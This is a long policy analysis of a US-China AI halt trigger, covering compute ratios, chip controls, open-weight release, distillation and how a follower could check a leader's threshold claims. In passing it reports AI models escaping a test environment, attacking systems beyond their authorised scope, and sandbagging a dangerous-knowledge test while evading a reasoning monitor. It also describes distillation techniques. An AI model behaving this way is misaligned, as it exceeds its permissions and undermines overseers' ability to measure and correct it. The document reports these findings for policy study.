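### ChinaTalk's case for slowing down alone

ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to a scenario in which the United States, without an agreement with China, limits its own companies' compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. It concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it, whereas many people assume that China would continue at about the same speed until it took the lead. In ChinaTalk's view, this strengthens the case for regulating without waiting for Beijing.

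According to this argument, Chinese laboratories save effort by following closely behind American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without American work to follow. Besides copying models, they can wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice environments for less than American laboratories paid. If an American laboratory slows down, its followers have less to draw on, and they lack the chips to make up the difference.

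The numbers support this for a moderate cut. An American laboratory that gave up half its compute would keep a lead of roughly three to five months. For a cut of three-quarters, the conclusion depends on how copying works, and there is little evidence about that. If Chinese laboratories rely less on American models than ChinaTalk suggests, they would slow down less.

The American lead averages seven months, but it could be much shorter in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software on its own. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese laboratories seem to be closest to American ones in this ability, and that this may be the biggest safety concern because AI research is mostly software work. Both governments would be testing for this ability under a halt trigger.

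The loss from limiting automated research is also harder to estimate than the loss from limiting compute. The 3.25-month figure comes from a period when people did most of the research. A leader that barred its laboratories from using automated researchers would give up a gain that past data can't measure. A follower that reached the same ability some months later would be free to use it, though with far fewer chips. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in staying ahead of Chinese competitors, argues that more compute also leads to more discoveries, so an advantage in chips compounds over time. If so, the loss from a long restriction would keep growing rather than level off at the values in the table.

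Anthropic says that its new safeguards against distillation have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, which makes slowing down safer for the United States. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

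### Chips bought while training is stopped

A halt on training doesn't close the chip factories, so both countries could keep adding chips. After a short halt, most of each country's chips would be ones it had before the halt. After five years, most would be new, so the ratio of the two countries' compute at the restart would be close to the ratio of the compute they added during the halt.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute depends heavily on export controls. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. If Chinese companies could buy chips freely in that proportion, the United States would restart with four times China's compute, and its lead would settle at around three months, assuming that copying closes half the gap. If China had only the chips it produced itself, the ratio would be near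 50 to one and the lead would settle at around nine months.

Tighter controls could widen the gap further. In *The Case for DUV Controls*, Khan's think tank, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, projects that by the mid-2030s China could be making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States if exports of chipmaking tools stopped today. At that ratio, the US lead would be almost 11 months.

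But a long halt could also help China. Chan cites a report that Chinese chip factories aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, and Astral Codex Ten writes that China expects to need about ten years to catch up with American chip production. A 12-month halt would end well before then, but the five-year halt that Plan A proposes would use up about half of that time if China's plan works. The projection of a hundredfold gap assumes that China's plan fails.

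### Whether the follower is stopped twice

Chinese negotiators could object that if export controls stay in place during a halt, their country's laboratories can neither train better models nor buy the chips they need for the restart. Beijing already treats related American measures as attempts to hold it back. When American companies and officials complained about distillation, China promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the complaints to "contain" its developers, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports.

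A joint halt would make the chip controls harder for China to offset, though Washington could answer that the controls existed before any halt and would slow China without one. In a race, Chinese laboratories can partly make up for their shortage of chips by learning from each new American model. Under a halt, they would not be allowed to train anything better, while the chip gap could go on growing. On the figures above, the United States would lead by about nine months some time after a long halt if China had only its own chips, compared with about three if it could buy freely. The controls would therefore set China back about six months, in addition to the effect of the halt itself.

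The American reply is that the controls give the United States a large enough lead to slow down. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the report in which the Institute for Progress set out its conditional pace limit, also recommends closing gaps in the controls on chips and chipmaking tools. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and less distillation could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that in a close race companies feel pressure to skip safety tests and governments hesitate to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go best while the United States is well ahead.

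Suppose the United States slows down alone but wants to keep a lead of at least three months. With 16 times China's compute, American laboratories could give up three-quarters of theirs and still keep that lead. With four times China's compute, they would start with a lead of about three months and could give up almost nothing. Under a separate halt, the leader would also need the chip controls to preserve its lead. The follower could hardly claim that both the controls and the halt had stopped it, since its laboratories would still be training.

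Under a joint halt, the leader doesn't need more chips to preserve its lead, because the follower has stopped too. Chip controls still protect the leader by slowing any secret training by the follower, but they also increase its lead after the restart. The follower's objection to the controls is therefore strongest under a joint halt. If Washington wants Beijing to stop at the first crossing, it will have to explain why American companies may buy chips during the halt and Chinese companies may not.

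## Open-weight release and learning from the leader's models

The two countries' laboratories differ in how they release their models, as well as in chips. Most leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' parameters, also called weights, while most American ones only sell access, so a halt trigger would interrupt a different kind of business in each country. Its rules would also have to account for both kinds of model, because a company can withdraw a closed model but not published weights.

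### Why Chinese laboratories publish and American ones don't

The practice grew out of Washington's restrictions on AI chips in October 2022 and OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT that November. Chinese developers rushed to respond, and many started by building on open models from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. By July 2026, however, Chinese laboratories themselves provided practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, an essay by the China scholar Graham Webster.

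Releasing a model's weights suits a company that is behind, because a customer who has never heard of a Chinese start-up can run its model on their own servers without sending the start-up any data. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) credits openness with winning Chinese companies trust and users around the world, at the cost of revenue. The companies usually keep their training data and training code private. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that American companies want the most capable system regardless of cost, while Chinese companies want the widest reach.

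Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that text models earn little in China and that growth now comes from demand abroad, which makes foreign users important to Chinese laboratories. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that smaller laboratories such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money. Open release also means they need fewer chips, since customers who run a model themselves supply the compute.

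Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) attributes the American preference for closed models to security and revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic want tight security while they pursue human-level AI, and the technology matters to the US military. The two companies also have far more revenue to protect than their Chinese competitors.

There are exceptions on both sides. Alibaba and ByteDance kept their top products closed in the summer of 2026, and both have income from other businesses. In the United States, Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for lower barriers to open models. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, and it profits when more people run AI on its chips. In July, 25 companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. A speaker at the Council on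 Foreign Relations pointed out that Anthropic did not sign. A ban on publishing model weights would therefore meet some American opposition too, but it would threaten the main product of several Chinese start-ups.

### Whether Beijing has begun to limit release

Official support for open models in China extends to President Xi Jinping. On July 17, the day after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, he urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he also warned in the speech about how fast AI is advancing. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The consultancy argues that openness has become a geopolitical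 position for China.

But Beijing was already considering limits. Earlier that July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access. In August, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had been predicting a crackdown since early 2025, yet the open releases had kept coming.

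On October 16, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

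ChinaTalk's analysis of the draft finds that no released Chinese model meets the first condition, since the largest training runs used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, meet the second. The third is vague enough to cover many more.

Two provisions make China's proposed export controls less strict for open models. Technology that is already public is exempt, and new open-source releases qualify for automatic licences, which allow exports to proceed upon registration, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubts that anyone yet knows what this would mean in practice. The exemption for public technology also gives laboratories a reason to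 publish large models before the rule becomes final.

The licences are still a proposal, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them that way on December 3, after public comment had closed. But a temporary duty to register exports has applied since October 16. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases, according to a state media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Beijing has begun to record releases and has drafted a power to refuse them, but no refusal is publicly known.

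Beijing could exercise a power to hold back model releases. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out their first approvals. Trivium China thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open release.

Some companies have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models.

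One item in the draft resembles a halt trigger because it depends on what a system can do. It would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that automatic licences cover only restricted technologies, so they would not apply to this prohibited one. But the exemption for public technology does apply, so the ban would not cover a dangerous model that somebody had already published. Beijing drafted this limit without a treaty, which suggests that it may accept some capability-based limits on publication when it sets them itself.

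### What publication does to a trigger

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Although disruptive, the order showed that a government can have a closed model withdrawn and later restored.

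Nobody could recall Kimi K3 once its weights were public. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Moonshot AI launched the model on July 16 and uploaded its full weights on July 27. The company could have changed its mind during those 11 days. Afterwards it could still have shut down its own service or deleted the file, but the copies on other people's machines would have kept working. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 could break out of a testing environment, though it did not go on to attack other companies. Even if it had done something much worse, a recall would have been impossible.

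The ability to recall a model also has a commercial cost. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, argues that it will be hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models after the revelation of this American "kill switch". A published model can't be recalled, which makes it dangerous past the threshold but is one of its main selling points below it. A customer in Jakarta or Nairobi who downloads Kimi K3 doesn't have to worry that Washington will order it withdrawn.

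A trigger that covers only training ignores this problem. Suppose a Chinese laboratory builds an automated researcher and stops training, as the rule requires. Unless the text says otherwise, it may still publish the very system that made it stop. Adding a ban on publication closes that hole, but the two kinds of laboratory pay very different amounts for it:

| What the trigger forbids | Added cost to a laboratory that never publishes | Added cost to a laboratory that publishes | Main danger left |
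|---|---|---|---|
| Training stronger systems | None | None | Publication of the system that crossed |
| Also publishing systems past the threshold | None | It can't publish its best system | Publication just below the threshold |
| Also publishing systems close to the threshold | None | It must stop publishing its best systems earlier | Stolen weights and mistakes in testing |

A Chinese laboratory could respond by selling access, as OpenAI does. The October draft would allow this, since using a restricted model through an online service doesn't count as exporting it. But the laboratory would then need enough chips to serve every customer itself, and it would lose customers who chose its model because they could run it privately. Alibaba can manage this, but for a start-up that is short of chips and depends on new releases to attract investors, a ban on publication could be as serious as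 a ban on training.

The leader has good reason to insist on a ban that starts below the threshold. If a Chinese laboratory published a model one month of progress short of it, closing that gap would take about 24 percent more compute, at 3.25 months of progress per doubling. A company starting from nothing would have to pay for the whole training run plus the extra 24 percent, while one starting from the published weights might need only the extra 24 percent. Real training doesn't add up so neatly, but far more companies and governments could afford the last step than the full run, and many would be outside the agreement.

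Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving material on cyber offence out of a model's training data is a good compromise but can't eliminate the risk. Someone who downloads the model can add such material back. Testers would therefore have to judge a published model by what a skilled outsider could turn it into, which is harder than judging it as released.

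Openness does help testers in another way, by letting them examine a model without first negotiating access to a company's servers. American and British evaluators could do this with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, and Chinese evaluators could do it with any model that Meta or Nvidia publishes. If a Chinese laboratory published a system past the threshold, anyone could check, whereas an American laboratory could cross it without anyone outside its own staff knowing.

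The follower would thus reveal more than the leader under the same treaty, but only after anyone could download its model. Until publication, an open laboratory's model is as private as a closed laboratory's. MacCarthy proposes that all models be reviewed before release and that American hosting sites accept foreign open models only if they pass. Hosts elsewhere could still distribute a model that failed.

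### How soon a published model catches up

The time between an American model crossing the trigger and a freely available equivalent appearing would depend on how far open-weight models lag. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months, based on the general ability of the best open-weight models from any country and the best models of any kind. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months by comparing two Chinese models with the frontier on cyber tasks alone.

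The four-month figure for open models is shorter than the seven-month average for Chinese models, which also covers closed models and the years before 2026, when the gap seems to have been wider. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so the difference doesn't mean that open models are ahead of Chinese ones.

If an American laboratory keeps an automated researcher private for two months and the open-weight lag is four months, a downloadable equivalent could appear about six months after the crossing, or about nine months if the lag is seven. A ban on publication that takes a year to negotiate after the first crossing could come too late.

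These lags come from a period when Chinese laboratories could study a steady supply of new American models. If that supply stopped, the next open equivalent might take much longer to appear.

### How followers learn from the leader

ChinaTalk describes the Chinese laboratories as "drafting" behind American ones, like a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another and out of the wind. Distillation is only one form of drafting. A follower can also adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, without spending compute on the experiments that failed, and it can buy older training data for less. Ideas also reach it through published research, gossip at San Francisco parties, and spying.

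To distil a model, a laboratory sends it many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because they also show how to reach the result. Companies commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to a Fudan University memo (2026). About 13 million of them came from MiniMax, whose campaign focused on autonomous coding. ChinaTalk puts a campaign by Alibaba, disclosed in September, at 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total. It also reports that Xiaomi harvested customers' coding sessions.

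That same month the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract American capabilities. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", as WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. Trivium China describes a newer Chinese argument that banning distillation is itself an unfair trading practice.

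The ministry's second point is true but doesn't address the alleged use of fake accounts. However, the numbers come largely from companies that compete with the accused, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned from them. Lohn told the commission that it isn't clear whether American statutes on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit this kind of distillation.

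American laboratories have meanwhile made it harder to learn from their models. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to flag extraction attempts. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI found that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

Even the 90 to 99 percent reduction that Anthropic claims can leave plenty to learn from. Cutting 151 million exchanges by 90 percent would leave about 15 million, roughly what all three laboratories collected in the February case, though each exchange would probably contain less useful material. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.5 million. ChinaTalk also describes a grey market of Chinese resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, some of whom sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct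 plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that training other models on this reasoning greatly improves them.

Coding ability is particularly hard to protect. When Claude works on a customer's software, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine, so each action is visible even if the reasoning isn't. A follower can record those actions, keep the ones that lead to working code, and then have its own model practise on similar problems, using tests to score its attempts. So coding, which both governments would be watching under a trigger on automated research, may be among the easiest abilities to copy.

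Chinese laboratories also learn from one another. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* relays an explanation heard in the industry, that DeepSeek publishes a strong general model and other companies close the remaining gap to the frontier with further training. If so, a ban on publication would make Chinese laboratories lose customers and also slow them down, because each would lose free access to the others' best work.

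### If the leader stops publishing

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies might gain little ground if American laboratories kept building at full speed but held each new model back for an extra six months of testing. Its reason is that the Chinese companies would also wait about six months longer for new American models to learn from. Both countries' models would reach the public later, with the gap between them much the same.

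ChinaTalk's own figures show what this depends on. They put the gap at about seven months between published models and nine between finished systems. Holding American models for six more months then gives these results, depending on how much it delays the follower:

| Delay to the follower | Gap between published models | Gap between finished systems |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |
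| 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| None | 1 month | 9 months |

In the first row, the gap between published models looks unchanged while the hidden American lead grows by two-thirds. In the last row, the Chinese model seems to have nearly caught up, although the American laboratory is as far ahead as before. Someone who sees only published models could therefore mistake a safety delay for a lost lead.

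The first row is close to the most that withholding could achieve. By ChinaTalk's estimates, the gap between finished systems would be about 15 to 16 months if Chinese laboratories had no American work to follow. The change would also take time, because Chinese laboratories could keep learning from models already public. Once the longer hold became routine, American models would again come out at the old rate, each six months later than it otherwise would have.

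In a halt, unlike a delay, the leader's systems also stop improving. If an American laboratory stops training but sells access to its automated researcher, Chinese laboratories have the whole halt to copy it. If it withholds that system, they can copy only older models. If the newest public model is two months of progress behind the withheld one, the follower would have to cover those two months with its own research. In Gan's model, a follower with nobody to copy moves at about 13 percent of the leader's normal speed, so this alone would take around 15 months.

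Under a separate halt, the leader could thus slow both countries by withholding its best system, even though the rule stops only one. Withholding it would cost American companies sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors. It would also reduce the leader's opportunity to sell more of what it has already built, which is one of its consolations during a halt.

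Anthropic's Mythos preview, which only selected organisations have been able to use since April 2026, is a partial test of whether withholding a model slows the follower. According to ChinaTalk's discussion of the model, a founder of Z.ai predicted a Chinese equivalent before the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS predicted one in February 2027. That would be a wait of about eight to ten months, slightly longer than the usual public gap. The longer wait is consistent with a slowdown, but these are forecasts, and Anthropic has since released other powerful models from which Chinese laboratories could learn.

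A strategy of withholding a model fails as soon as the model is stolen, and withholding it makes theft more attractive. Lohn points out that China can't try Mythos, so it would have to steal the model to learn what Mythos can do. An American laboratory that stops publishing during a halt would need better security than one that sells access to the same model, because its rivals would have no easier way to study the model than stealing it.

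The strategy would also fail if Chinese laboratories depend less on American models than ChinaTalk believes. At half the leader's normal speed, the follower would cover the last two months of progress in four months instead of 15. Practice in coding could make this possible, since a model that learns from test results doesn't need a stronger model to imitate. A breakthrough at DeepSeek that other Chinese companies build on could too. Laboratories with more compute are probably more likely to find such advances, but a halt could depend on a single exception. Withholding models would also achieve less if defences against distillation were good, because Chinese laboratories would already be learning less from each American release.

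Withholding a model also affects whether China would agree to stop. If an American laboratory announced that its model had crossed the threshold and kept the model private, it would protect its lead, but Chinese evaluators could not test the model that their own laboratories were supposed to stop for.

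## Why the follower may doubt the leader's warning

On the day an American model crossed the threshold, the American laboratory would have the model, the tests and the results. Chinese officials would have only the announcement and any documents released with it. A joint halt would require them to shut down their most valuable work on the word of the country that gains most from their stopping.

The follower could suspect two opposite kinds of dishonesty. The leader might declare that the threshold has been crossed before any system can do AI research without people, in order to freeze the follower. The leader would be most tempted to do this when its lead is about to shrink. If the gap is seven months now and the leader expects it to be five in a year, a joint halt today preserves two months of lead that it would otherwise lose. Or the leader might cross the threshold and say nothing, so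 that its own training can continue. Beijing would then receive no warning, just as if no American system had come close.

Even an honest leader may not be sure whether its AI has crossed a dangerous threshold. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to decide for themselves whether their models had crossed thresholds they considered dangerous, and outsiders could check only part of the evidence.

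### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under its own Preparedness Framework, whose highest grade is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this grade in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

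On August 7, after a few days of internal tests on the unreleased Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. On August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with tighter limits on access to its strongest hacking abilities.

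A halt trigger would need a single start date. A halt from August 7 would have stopped Chinese laboratories based on a few days of preliminary tests, while a halt from September 1 would have given OpenAI another 25 days with a model it already suspected of crossing the threshold. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra during those days, but it restarted a large training run on August 28, four days before it announced the crossing. This broke no rule, since OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards at the Critical level, and the company said it had put them in place. A Chinese negotiator could still ask why DeepSeek should halt over a warning when OpenAI had kept training despite it.

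Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI made the determination itself. Its own staff also ran the most important tests, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, told it to break in, and supervised for safety without offering ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but only against a version that lacked some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the names of both products because some systems might still have the flaws.

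Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one case Astra broke into part of a common browser, but the protective layer that normally contains such an attack was switched off for the test.

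Irregular confirmed a large jump in ability, but not the success against well-defended systems that the Critical grade requires. OpenAI's and Irregular's results may both be right, because OpenAI chose its own targets and let Astra use up to 64 helper agents. But without the product names, an outsider can't tell how well defended each target was. A sceptic in Beijing could cite Irregular's results as evidence that OpenAI declared too early that the Critical threshold had been crossed.

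Public benchmarks don't settle whether the leader's warning is true. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used it instead. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 newer flaws. This makes it much harder for a model to rely on memory, but outsiders have to trust a test that the company built and ran.

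The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had access to Astra and, for the system card, examined how well people could follow the model's reasoning. It had limited time, did not finish the tests in which the model acts on its own, and did not assess the Critical threshold. On September 28, AISI published a new evaluation in which Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a test with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into them 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. The two evaluations used different set-ups, so neither refutes the other, but OpenAI's alone would have given a more reassuring picture.

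Outsiders can at least verify a working attack. OpenAI sent its findings to the organisations that maintain the affected software, and they can check whether the flaws are real. Automated research would be harder to confirm. To measure it, OpenAI tests whether a model can find 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments and write fast code for the company's own hardware. Astra found 78 percent of the bugs, and OpenAI graded its ability in this field below High, the level under Critical. Outsiders would need OpenAI's private research and equipment to repeat those tests.

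### Anthropic's finding that its models fell short

Anthropic faced a similar question about weapons and reached the opposite answer. Its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk are CB-1, which concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns new ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic also judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2, the threshold at which a model could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a new weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* assessed the public evidence for that judgement from outside the company. The review notes that the judgement depends on tests that take a lot of human work, so outsiders can't easily repeat them. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was introduced in May.

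Showing that a model falls short of a threshold is harder than showing that it has crossed one. One successful attack proves that a model is capable of it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave the model the wrong tools or too little time. This is why OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A model may also fail a test on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. Astra underperformed only on instruction, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did so secretly without being told to.

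An American statement that no system has crossed the halt threshold may be sincere but wrong. Outside testing could reduce this problem but not remove it, because Beijing would still have to trust that the testers had seen the laboratory's most capable system.

### How much an offer should change the follower's mind

If Chinese officials can't fully check the evidence, they can look at what the leader is willing to give up. Suppose they start out thinking the American leader is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic. A sincere leader fears the capability and wants the danger to stop, while an opportunistic one mainly wants to keep China behind. The percentages that follow are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

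The leader proposes a joint halt, which would stop both countries as soon as either crosses the threshold. A sincere leader would propose it 90 percent of the time. An opportunist would propose it 60 percent of the time, because it would freeze China in second place. Out of 100 leaders, 50 of each kind, the sincere ones would make 45 proposals and the opportunists 30. Since 45 of the 75 proposals would be sincere, a proposal should raise Chinese officials' belief that the leader is sincere from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

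Now suppose that the leader instead offers a separate halt, under which it stops alone until China reaches the threshold too. A sincere leader might do this half the time and an opportunist 5 percent of the time. That makes 25 sincere offers and 2.5 opportunistic ones, so belief rises to about 91 percent. The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, is

**odds after the offer = odds before × (chance that a sincere leader makes it ÷ chance that an opportunist makes it)**

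The joint halt proposal multiplies the odds that the warning is sincere by 1.5, and the separate one multiplies them by ten. Officials who have spent years under American chip controls might start with a 20 percent belief in the warning instead of 50. The joint proposal would then raise that to only 27 percent, and the separate one to 71. Repeating the joint proposal every month would hardly help, since an opportunist who makes it once will make it again.

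An offer to halt alone is better evidence of a sincere warning than an offer to halt jointly, because a sincere leader can gain from halting alone when an opportunist would lose. Suppose each month of lead is worth one point to either leader, and stopping the danger is worth ten points to the sincere leader but only one to the opportunist. A joint halt preserves the lead, so both gain. Halting alone long enough to lose a seven-month lead leaves the sincere leader three points better off and the opportunist six points worse off, even if it removes the danger just as well as a joint halt.

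An offer that is unattractive to the leader does not by itself show that the leader's warning is sincere. If sincere and insincere leaders found the offer equally unattractive, they would make it equally often, and the follower's officials would learn nothing from it.

A sincere leader might still refuse to stop alone if it believes that a Chinese system would be just as dangerous as an American one, since stopping alone would then leave much of the risk in place. The example therefore puts a sincere leader's chance of offering a separate halt at 50 percent, not 90. This makes refusing a separate halt weaker evidence than offering one. On the figures above, a refusal lowers belief in the leader's sincerity from 50 to about 34 percent.

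OpenAI's conduct in August was closer to the kind of evidence that requires the leader to give something up. The company says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a hacking test in July. It warned users that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. No Chinese competitor had to stop, so OpenAI could not have declared the crossing to freeze one.

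The delays are still imperfect evidence of sincerity. OpenAI had to repair its security after the break-in anyway, and a company that announces an exceptionally capable hacking model also advertises how good its models are. The same announcement would be even less convincing under a joint halt treaty. It would also stop every laboratory in China, which would give the leader a new motive to issue a warning even if it didn't believe it.

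### When a costly offer is really cheap

The jump to 91 percent depends on the assumption that opportunists almost never offer a separate halt. If they offered one 25 percent of the time, the follower's belief would rise only to 67 percent. They would have more reason to offer one if they had found a way to avoid its disadvantages.

An American government might have several ways to protect its lead during a halt. If it kept chip controls in place and its laboratories withheld their best systems, Chinese laboratories might have little to copy and few chips to make up for it. At the speed Gan gives for a follower with nobody to copy, the leader would lose less than two months of its seven-month lead in a 12-month separate halt, rather than all of it. Separate restart dates for the two countries could restore even that lost time.

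Chinese officials would need to read the whole offer before deciding how much it revealed about American sincerity. An American promise to stop alone would be strong evidence if both countries restarted on the same date and Chinese laboratories could keep advancing quickly in the meantime. If each country had a separate restart date and chip controls were tighter, the same promise might be little better evidence than a joint halt.

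China can learn more from what the leader does than from what it offers. If the leader expects China to reject a separate halt, it loses nothing by proposing one. If it has already stopped its largest training run, it has given something up, whatever China does next. But a government can't easily prove that every laboratory has stopped, so even this evidence depends partly on inspection.

### The follower's own calls for a halt

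American officials have the same doubt when China proposes a halt. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it expects American companies to obey the rules while Chinese ones ignore them, and because it knows it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. On this view, a Chinese warning about AI is weak evidence of what China fears.

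The reasoning about costly offers applies here in reverse. A separate halt would let Chinese laboratories advance while American ones stood still, so both a worried Chinese government and an ambitious one would be glad to propose it. A joint halt would freeze China in second place, and an ambitious government would avoid it if it had to comply. The table again uses invented percentages and a starting belief of 50 percent:

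| Who proposes it | Rule | Chance that a sincere state proposes it | Chance that an opportunist does | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Joint halt | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Leader | Separate halt | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| Follower | Separate halt | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Follower | Joint halt with effective inspections | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Follower | Joint halt without inspections | 50% | 60% | 45% |

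The last row covers the possibility of cheating, which Dodge and Hochberg raise. If China could keep training in secret, a joint halt would attract an opportunistic government, because only the Americans would really stop. The proposal would then slightly lower American belief in Chinese sincerity. With effective inspections, the same proposal would raise that belief to 83 percent, because a government that planned to cheat would have much more to lose.

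Dodge and Hochberg doubt that inspections could ever be good enough. They point out that a model can switch from writing a legal brief to helping with a hacking campaign without any change an inspector could see. This is a stronger objection to rules about how people use AI than to a halt on training, which inspectors could monitor through chips and power use. Their evidence about Chinese intentions is also indirect. Because there is no AI treaty for China to have broken, they cite its record on trade agreements and earlier violations by Germany and the Soviet Union.

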